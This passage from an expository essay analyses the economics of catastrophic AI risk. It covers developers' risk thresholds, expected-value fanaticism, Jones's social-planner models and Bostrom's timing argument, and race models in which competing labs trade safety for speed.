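Some people have set that level very low. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project that built the first atomic bomb, heard in 1942 that the explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Compton first thought Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity, which would make π zero. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million. Musk, by contrast, says he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing him. If he means it, the reward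 is worth at least a ninth as much to him as his life if the risk is 10 percent, and at least a quarter as much if it is 20 percent.

A superhuman system might also offer a much longer life, which money can't buy now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to having a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill you. He argues that because everyone alive today is going to die anyway, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. A founder could reason the same way about himself. Suppose he has 40 years left, expects to live for 200 if the system works, and values every year equally. Launching gives him a longer expected life if the risk of catastrophe is below 80 percent, since a 20 percent chance of 200 years equals 40 expected years.

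*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. They count their own remaining years but not the generations who would never be born. But people don't have to be selfish, and getting older doesn't make everyone want to gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58 and says he finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances.

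Fear of death also has little effect on a company's share price. Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a 10 percent chance of killing her. If she refuses to buy its shares, someone else will, and she will be in just as much danger. The shares pay nothing in a catastrophe, but she would have no use for the money then. So she may as well buy them if they are a good investment in the cases where she survives. She could vote to stop the project, but a small shareholder's vote rarely changes the outcome.

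The restraint still has some value, and it most affects the people with the most control over a developer.

A founder who is comfortable and expects a normal lifespan would probably refuse a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, however large the payoff. But AI leaders have put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, which is low enough that some of them might accept it, especially if they believe a rival will build the system anyway.

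### When the prize is uncertain

So far V has been a known number, but nobody knows what a superhuman system would earn. The usual approach is to average over the possible payoffs, and a very small chance of a very large payoff can then determine the result.

The classic example is the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so every possible prize adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

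(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who judged bets by expected value alone would give up everything they own to play once, even though they would have a 15 in 16 chance of winning $16 or less.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli answered that money matters less to people the more of it they have. A more practical answer is that no casino can pay an infinite prize. If the casino could pay at most $1.1 trillion, the game would be worth only $41.

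A developer's forecast can have the same problem. Suppose a firm would have to invest $200 billion in a project with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, in which case it would lose another $100 billion. It expects its system to be an ordinary product worth $100 billion, which gives the project an expected loss of $200 billion. But it also sees a one in 1,000 chance that V will be $2.7 quadrillion, the highest estimate in the previous section. This raises the average prize to about $2.8 trillion and gives the project an expected gain of $1.15 trillion. If the chance is actually one in 10,000, the firm should expect to lose $65 billion, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for something that has never happened.

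Philosophers know a more extreme version as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return tomorrow with twice the money in it. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more. Whatever probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A company that tells investors it might capture the light cone of all future value is making a similar offer, although it has real products and investors can check some of its claims.

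The view that Pascal should hand over the wallet is called fanaticism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* defines it more exactly as the view that for any guaranteed amount of moral value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you but has a one in a billion chance of giving you and your family and friends a happy life of a trillion years. Drinking it gives you an expected lifespan of 1,000 years, so a fanatic would do it.

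This is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down trades that look attractive. Someone who is certain to receive a benefit would probably accept a trade that made it ten times as large but 1 percent less likely. After a little over 2,000 such trades, their chance of getting anything would be less than one in a billion. To avoid that outcome, they have to refuse one of the trades, even though it looks as good as the one before it.

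Another way out is to put a ceiling on total value. But then the worth of an extra benefit depends on how much good there has been so far, because that determines how close the world already is to the ceiling. You might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to take a gamble today. Wilkinson thinks this kind of consequence is worse than fanaticism.

Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. This is dangerous in AI development because the risks of separate releases add up, so a developer could ignore each one and still end up taking a large risk.

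Fanaticism can also forbid almost everything. Häggström notes that on some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending humanity has an expected death toll in the trillions. Crossing a street might have a higher chance than that of leading to a global catastrophe, so someone who took these calculations literally could never cross one.

A firm doesn't need to settle this dispute. The philosophers are mostly arguing about moral value, and a billion happy lives could be a billion times as good as one. But the value of money to the people who receive it doesn't grow in proportion to the amount. Physical and political limits also cap what a developer could keep, just as a casino can pay out only so much. A developer therefore has good reason to give little weight to the most extreme forecasts of V. Expected value still fails as a check on risk,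 because the threshold is already 94 percent for a prize of $1.6 trillion and a private loss of $100 billion.

### What a firm without rivals has to protect

The risk threshold compares going ahead with never going ahead, but a firm without rivals can also wait until it has a safer system. It has a strong reason to consider waiting, because it would lose the prize in a catastrophe, and this reason gets stronger as the prize grows.

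Suppose a $10 billion safety program would reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the prize, V, is $100 billion, the program protects an expected $1 billion, too little to justify the cost. If V is $10 trillion, it protects an expected $100 billion, ten times the cost. A lone firm should therefore spend more on safety as the prize grows.

Delay is more complicated, because waiting for a bigger prize also costs more. Let the firm choose how much effort to put into safety. More effort lowers the risk, p, and pushes back the arrival time, t. If the firm discounts the future at a rate r, the bet is worth

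e^(−rt) × [(1 − p)V − pL]

today, leaving out money it has already spent. The first factor converts a future sum into today's money.

A little more effort changes the risk by p′, which is negative, and the arrival time by t′, which is positive. The safer system raises the value in brackets by −p′(V + L). The delay costs a fraction r t′ of the whole value in brackets. The firm should keep adding effort until the two are equal:

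−p′(V + L) = r t′ × [(1 − p)V − pL]

Now divide both sides by V. If L is tiny compared with V, the terms containing L/V are close to zero, which leaves −p′ = r t′(1 − p), or

−p′/(1 − p) = r t′

V no longer appears. The left side is the percentage by which extra effort raises the chance of survival, and the right side is the percentage of the prize's value that the firm loses by waiting.

For example, suppose the firm could launch today with a 20 percent risk, or wait a year and make the system safer. At a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting has the higher expected value if it raises the chance of survival by more than 5 percent, from 80 percent to above 84 percent. This threshold is the same whether the prize is $1 trillion or $1 quadrillion, as long as L is negligible.

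If L is $100 billion, the size of the prize does make some difference:

| V | Risk threshold, p* | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 1.50 points |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 3.55 points |
| $10 trillion | 99% | 3.95 points |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 4 points |

The firm becomes less patient as the prize, V, grows, because its private loss matters less by comparison. But this effect soon levels off. However large V becomes, the firm will still wait a year if doing so cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. Its discount rate matters much more. If its investors want a return of 15 percent a year, the necessary cut rises to 12 points.

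In recent economic models, the size of the prize matters less than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out what single speed developers would choose if they maximized their joint profit as one firm. The prize cancels out of the calculation, so they would accept another month of delay whenever it improved their chance of survival by more than the monthly discount rate, which Gan assumes is 0.25 percent.

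*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm that earns profits while it improves its technology, where each improvement might cause a disaster that ends those profits forever. A monopolist stops when the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk. Suppose the next system would add $1 billion a year to profits and has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. A monopolist that earns $10 billion a year would gain 10 percent and should go ahead, but one that earns $100 billion would gain only 1 percent and should stop. In one of the paper's examples, making the whole prize larger doesn't change the stopping point. In another, a larger market makes firms stop earlier, because they already earn good profits and have proportionally less to gain.

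A single developer is even more cautious in Polborn's model, which assumes that a stronger system helps a developer only by beating its competitors. Without competitors, the developer has no reason to take any risk. This conclusion is probably too optimistic, since a stronger system could also earn more from customers.

These results depend on the firm already having the prize, or being confident that it can still win it later. A developer that earns $10 billion a year and could earn $1 trillion with one more system would accept a risk of up to 99 percent if its only alternative were to give up the project. A huge prize therefore distorts the decision about whether to go ahead at all, and it makes fines less effective because they are small by comparison. But a lone firm would rush only if it had some other reason to, such as impatient investors or a rival that could take the whole prize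 while it waits.

Even a patient firm could move much sooner than is good for everyone else. At a 5 percent discount rate, it would refuse to wait a year to cut the risk from 20 to 17 percent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, waiting would prevent 240 million expected deaths. The firm would make the same choice if the prize were a tenth as large, because L excludes the deaths in both cases.

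## Whether society should accept the same gamble

A developer can accept a high risk of catastrophe because it counts so few of the losses. But it also counts few of the gains, since most of the benefit of a superhuman system would go to other people. Society as a whole has far more to lose than the developer but also far more to gain, so it isn't obvious that it would settle on a lower risk.

Economists approach this question by imagining a social planner who makes one choice for everybody to maximize total wellbeing. The planner's choice is a standard for judging a firm's choice.

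### Growth against the chance that everyone dies

In *The AI Dilemma* (American Economic Review: Insights, 2024), the Stanford economist Jones works out what a planner would do. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 percent richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone.

To compare the two, the planner needs a price for life. American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million, or about $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

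If the risk is 1 percent, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption (1 percent of six). The year also adds 10 percent to consumption, so the planner goes ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and the planner never starts. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but the right choice depends on which one applies, and nobody could reliably tell them apart.

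A planner who accepts the gamble also has to decide when to stop. As people get richer, they care less about extra money and have more to lose by dying. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, a 1 percent risk of death cancels out the benefit of 10 percent growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

### Gamma and the ceiling on wellbeing

Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ). Suppose one person is twice as rich as another. An extra dollar does the richer person half as much good if γ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. In Jones's model, a person who consumes c has wellbeing

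u = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

except that when γ is exactly 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of c. Death counts as zero, and ū is a constant that Jones sets so that a year of life has the right value today.

If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula simplifies to u = 7 − 1/c. Wellbeing today is 6. Someone twice as rich has 6.5, someone four times as rich has 6.75, and wellbeing approaches 7 as wealth grows without limit. Utility is bounded like this whenever γ is above 1. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, so wellbeing can rise forever.

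How long the planner uses the AI depends heavily on γ. With a yearly risk of 1 percent and a γ of 1, she uses it for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one in three chance of ending humanity. With a γ of 2, she stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

### The highest risk worth taking

Jones's second model is closer to the developer's bet, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows much faster. Jones considers two cases of faster growth, one at 10 percent a year and the other an instant jump to infinite consumption, which represents the most extreme growth explosions. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

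| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth. The planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, half of it for the chance of dying, so a wellbeing of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth slowly raises wellbeing towards that ceiling of 7, which already makes the future worth 325. Growth of 10 percent raises that value to about 342, and infinite consumption can't raise it above 350. A gamble that yields 350 with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise, is therefore worse than a certain 325 once p exceeds 7.1 percent.

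For infinite consumption, Jones derives a general formula:

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/d)

Here v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption (6), g is growth without AI (2 percent) and d is the discount rate (2 percent). If γ is 3, the first fraction is 1/(1 + 2 × 6), or 1/13, and the second is 1/(1 + 2 × 1), or 1/3. Their product is 1/39, about 2.6 percent. With this γ, the ceiling on wellbeing is 6.5 and today's wellbeing is 6, so the gap is 1/13 of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would close two thirds of that gap anyway, after discounting, which leaves the 1/3.

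An unbounded payoff in money therefore need not be unbounded in welfare. But if γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature uses values of γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result. If the risk of extinction can't be cut to zero, the planner in their model often prefers not to develop AI that can do all human work, and this changes only if utility has no ceiling.

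Much depends on γ, but the evidence for its value is limited. Economists infer it from how people save, insure themselves and accept risk for higher pay at ordinary incomes, and they have no data on how people behave when they become a thousand times richer.

The model also implies that people should disagree about how much risk to accept, depending on how much they consume. Suppose γ is 2 and nobody expects ordinary growth. An average American would accept a 14 percent risk for infinite wealth. Someone who consumes ten times as much already has a wellbeing of 6.9 and would accept only 1.4 percent, so by this arithmetic the billionaires who run AI companies should be among the most cautious people. Someone who consumes half the average would accept 29 percent. The formula doesn't work for people much poorer than that, because it implies that life is no better than death at a seventh of average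 American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less.

### Longer lives

The low cutoffs apply if AI only makes people richer. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent if γ is 3. With infinite consumption, the cutoffs are 30.4 and 26.9 percent.

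Added years of life can be compared directly with the years put at risk. Extra money adds less and less to wellbeing as people get richer, whereas a longer life gives them more time at whatever wellbeing they have. Halving the death rate lowers the planner's discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a steady life is worth the equivalent of 67 years instead of 50. That alone would justify a 25 percent risk, even if nobody became richer. When γ is 3, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by less than two percentage points.

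Some AI leaders put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. If γ is 2 or 3, that range is therefore above the planner's cutoff when AI only makes people rich, but below it when AI also doubles lifespans. Nearly all of the case for going ahead comes from better medicine.

A planner who gives more weight to the future may accept either less or more risk, depending on whether AI brings medical gains. Without them, the planner is more cautious because the gamble puts a longer future at stake. When Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls to 0.9 percent if γ is 3, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91 percent.

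That last figure is suspect because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain consists of extra people. In another of his examples, with a steady number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still very high, but a planner would accept it only if the medicine were certain to follow.

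### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom's paper on timing, which compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, depends on medicine even more heavily. Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, meaning that he counts the interests of people who exist now and leaves out those who might exist later. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately gives them a longer expected life than never launching if

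(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3 percent. Discounting matters a great deal here as well. At 3 percent a year, most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for almost nothing, and Bostrom's equations give a cutoff of about 44 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. About 170,000 people die every day during the wait. In his simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work reduces it slowly.

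Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before release, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer following this plan would have to stop when it is closest to the payoff. He accepts that a leader can pause only until a rival catches up, and that leads are now a few months at most.

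Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. But Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

Readers who commented on Bostrom's paper online mostly objected to whose interests it counts. One compared the person-affecting view to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others to survive. The same reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Another pointed out that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a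 more plausible ethics and was worth examining separately.

Another weakness of the simple version is that it treats a thousand extra years as a thousand times as good as one, much as a shareholder treats dollars. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot, as Bostrom acknowledges, even though their expected number of years would be the same as if they declined. In his later versions, each added year is worth less than the one before, but the decline is gradual and the total value has no upper limit.

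The operation also looks worse if there is another treatment. Bostrom grants that if people expected ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. Weaker AI systems might help find such a treatment, so the case for a risky launch depends partly on how much medicine can do without superintelligence.

### How much to spend on safety

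So far the planner has taken the risk as given, but she could also pay to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million value of life. To avoid a 1 percent chance of death, a person should be willing to pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

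How much people should spend to reduce the risk depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or more than $13,000 a year for each American. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

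That is a large sum for a third of a percentage point, and it follows from the value Jones puts on life. If he halves either the initial risk or the value of life, the best share is still 8.3 percent. His 1 percent is also low. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 researchers in the field, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn ones. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average share rose to 20.7 percent. The results vary widely, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

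In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with unbounded utility may accept the gamble because the payoff can outweigh the risk, but would still pay a great deal to make AI safer.

### What the planner leaves out

Jones counts extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. By that count, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10 percent risk either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to remember the dead, finish what they started or have children. If it is worse, the cutoffs should be lower than those in the table.

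Counting future people could lower them much further. But Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that if every possible future person counts fully, people alive now should reduce the risk of extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government can't run its policy on that basis. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on people alive today, already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's figures support this. His 15.8 percent is calculated with no value placed on future generations, and it rises to 29.5 percent if people care about just one generation as large as their own.

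His cutoffs also compare using AI now with never using it. A planner might accept a 20 percent risk rather than never use AI, but still prefer to wait. Jones acknowledges this and suggests that his calculation applies once further delay no longer makes AI safer. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing for safety work. It also allows for growth from sources other than AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

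How long to wait depends on whether the aim is to protect individual lives or humanity's survival as a whole. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people who face a 20 percent risk should wait another year if that would cut the risk by more than about two percentage points, which roughly makes up for the deaths in the meantime. For humanity's survival, individual deaths matter less than other dangers that could end the species. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers survival at this level and finds that a risk of a few percent could still be rational to accept. If the other dangers had a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, waiting another year would be worthwhile for a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

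The planner also acts without anyone's consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a superhuman system would put everyone at risk at once, including people whose own cutoff is far lower than the average. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date suits everybody. When a reader objected that his analysis left out the patient's preferences, he replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

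That is true, but it doesn't entitle the developer to launch. Governments do impose risks on people who never agreed to them, by building roads or approving power stations, and nobody could govern if every citizen had a veto. Refusing to launch would also impose a decision on a dying person who wanted the treatment. But voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it. A company that launches because its own calculation came out positive has no public mandate, even if a planner would have reached the same answer.

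### The planner and the shareholder

A risk-neutral shareholder values every dollar equally, as if γ were zero. The table compares her threshold, given a $10 trillion prize and a $100 billion private loss, with the planner's cutoffs when γ is 3.

| Who decides | What success brings | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | $10 trillion | 99% |
| Planner | Infinite consumption for everyone | 2.6% |
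| Planner | Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 26.9% |

A larger prize would raise only the shareholder's threshold, because the planner's consumption is already infinite.

At a risk of 20 percent, the shareholder and the planner who expects longer lives would both rather launch than give up the project, but they could still disagree about when to launch. A firm with a discount rate of 5 percent would not wait a year to cut the risk to 17 percent. The people in Bostrom's simplest timing model would wait, even though they care only about their own remaining years.

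## How competition for the prize reduces safety

A firm that waits for a safer system may lose the prize to a rival, a risk it wouldn't face if it had no rivals. Economists call this kind of competition, in which a firm's chance of winning the prize depends on being ahead of the others, a contest.

### Spending to win

In the simplest contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends $2 billion while its rivals together spend $3 billion has a 40 percent chance of winning.

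Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize V, and each spends x. One extra dollar then raises a firm's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). The firm keeps spending until the extra dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings:

V × (n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, so x = V × (n − 1)/n²

Three firms competing for $10 trillion would each spend two ninths of it, or about $2.2 trillion. Each would have a one in three chance of winning, worth $3.3 trillion, so each would expect a net gain of $1.1 trillion. Together they would spend $6.7 trillion, about nine times what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. In this formula, spending rises in proportion to the prize without limit, so the firms would spend ten times as much if the prize were ten times larger.

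Adding firms lowers what each one spends but raises the total. The formula predicts that two firms will together spend half the value of the prize, and ten will spend 90 percent. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes an older claim, Posner's postulate, that rivals together spend the full value of the prize. In laboratory contests, people commonly spend more than the formula predicts.

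From the firms' point of view, most of this money is wasted. If all three cut their spending by 90 percent, each would still have a one in three chance of winning. But if only one firm cut its spending, it would probably lose.

A large prize causes this only if spending affects who wins. *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula that accounts for how strongly spending affects each firm's chance. If a firm's chance depended on the square root of its spending, so that spending four times as much as a rival made it only twice as likely to win as the rival, each firm would spend half as much, or $1.1 trillion. If spending had no effect on who won, the firms would spend nothing, however large the prize.

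Competition becomes dangerous when a firm can get ahead by giving up safety, for example by testing a new system for two weeks instead of two months. If firms competed only through research spending, three of them could spend $6.7 trillion and still be careful throughout.

### What patent races add

In a patent race, two or more firms pursue the same new product or process (Belleflamme, 2014, *Patent races*). Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that some patent races and spending contests are mathematically the same game, but patent races make the value of speed easier to see.

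Suppose a firm will finish a new drug on June 3, and its rival will finish the same drug on June 2. If the firm hurries and finishes on June 1, it gains a patent worth $1 billion, but patients get the drug only one day sooner. Nearly all of the firm's gain is money its rival would otherwise have made, so it may pay far more for speed than speed is worth to everyone else.

Economists' models differ on whether more rivals lead each firm to invest more in research. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms pay for their research up front, and each invests less when more rivals enter. In a 1980 version by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, firms pay as they go, and each invests more. In both models, the discovery comes sooner when there are more rivals.

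Later models let firms watch each other's progress. A firm that falls far behind may give up, which eases the pressure on the leader. But a firm that is only somewhat behind can be dangerous if it can cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two hostile states racing to deploy a risky technology. A laggard with little chance of catching up holds back, but a more capable one may gamble on an unsafe version because it can't win any other way.

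*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. Participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their choices risked only their own payoffs, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have endangered everyone else.

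Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that research in the classic patent-race models never exposes the firms to a common disaster. At worst, the losers waste their money.

### A race in which the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that can end in disaster, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

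For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.6. Once a team has won, the chance of disaster depends only on that team's safety level, s. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which is 60 percent here.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

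Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams cannot tell themselves apart, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, es, whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it d/n. Cutting safety stops being worthwhile when the gain and the cost are equal:

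d × es/μ = d/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the probability of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With five teams (n = 5), an enmity of 1 (e = 1) and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of a disaster is 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, so the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

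| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the relative importance of capability) of 4, the risk of catastrophe is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

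Surprisingly, information increases the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak can see that its only hope is to gamble. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and takes every precaution. The runner-up can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below 0.7, and if enmity is 1, it would rather have a 70 percent chance of success than let the leader win. So the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

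This result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, adds luck to the model. Cutting corners then does less to help a team win, and teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to do it. Under these conditions, public information is often safer than private information, although enmity still raises the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) likewise describes public knowledge as helpful unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Even in the original model, public information can be safer than private information when capability and enmity are both low.

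Emery and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race usually becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be weak teams that cut more corners and because each team relies on the other to be careful.

The race leaves all the teams worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates the payoff a team can expect before it knows how capable it will be. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and public information, this expected payoff is about 0.07. It would be 0.2 if all five took every precaution, because each would have a one in five chance of winning and the winner's AI would always work.

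The model has less to say about how large the prize is. Because success always counts as 1 and disaster as 0, a prize of $1 trillion and a prize of $1 quadrillion look the same. The size of the prize can matter only through enmity. A developer that loses to a successful rival misses the prize, V, while in a catastrophe it also suffers its private loss, L. If money is all it cares about, then

e = V/(V + L)

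This is also the risk threshold, p*, for a developer that has already made its investment. If L is $100 billion and five teams know nothing about their capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent as the prize grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but only to 60 percent at $10 trillion.

### Three labs and a shared danger

Gan models three labs that choose how fast to develop AI during a critical period. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research.

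More capability research shortens the critical period, but it leaves a lab with less safety knowledge at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth L and one also wins the prize, which Gan sets at three times L. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, from 33 percent when three labs are level to 55 percent when it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

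When the three labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. They get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule instead holds all three to the research share that maximizes their combined profit, the period takes 69 months and the probability is about 6 percent.

The common rule allows only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, but this is still enough for some research to continue because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By month 69, they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. It is uncertain whether anyone would keep buying chips at that rate if nobody were racing. A less drastic rule would achieve much less. If it could delay the end of the critical period by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would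 still be 47 percent.

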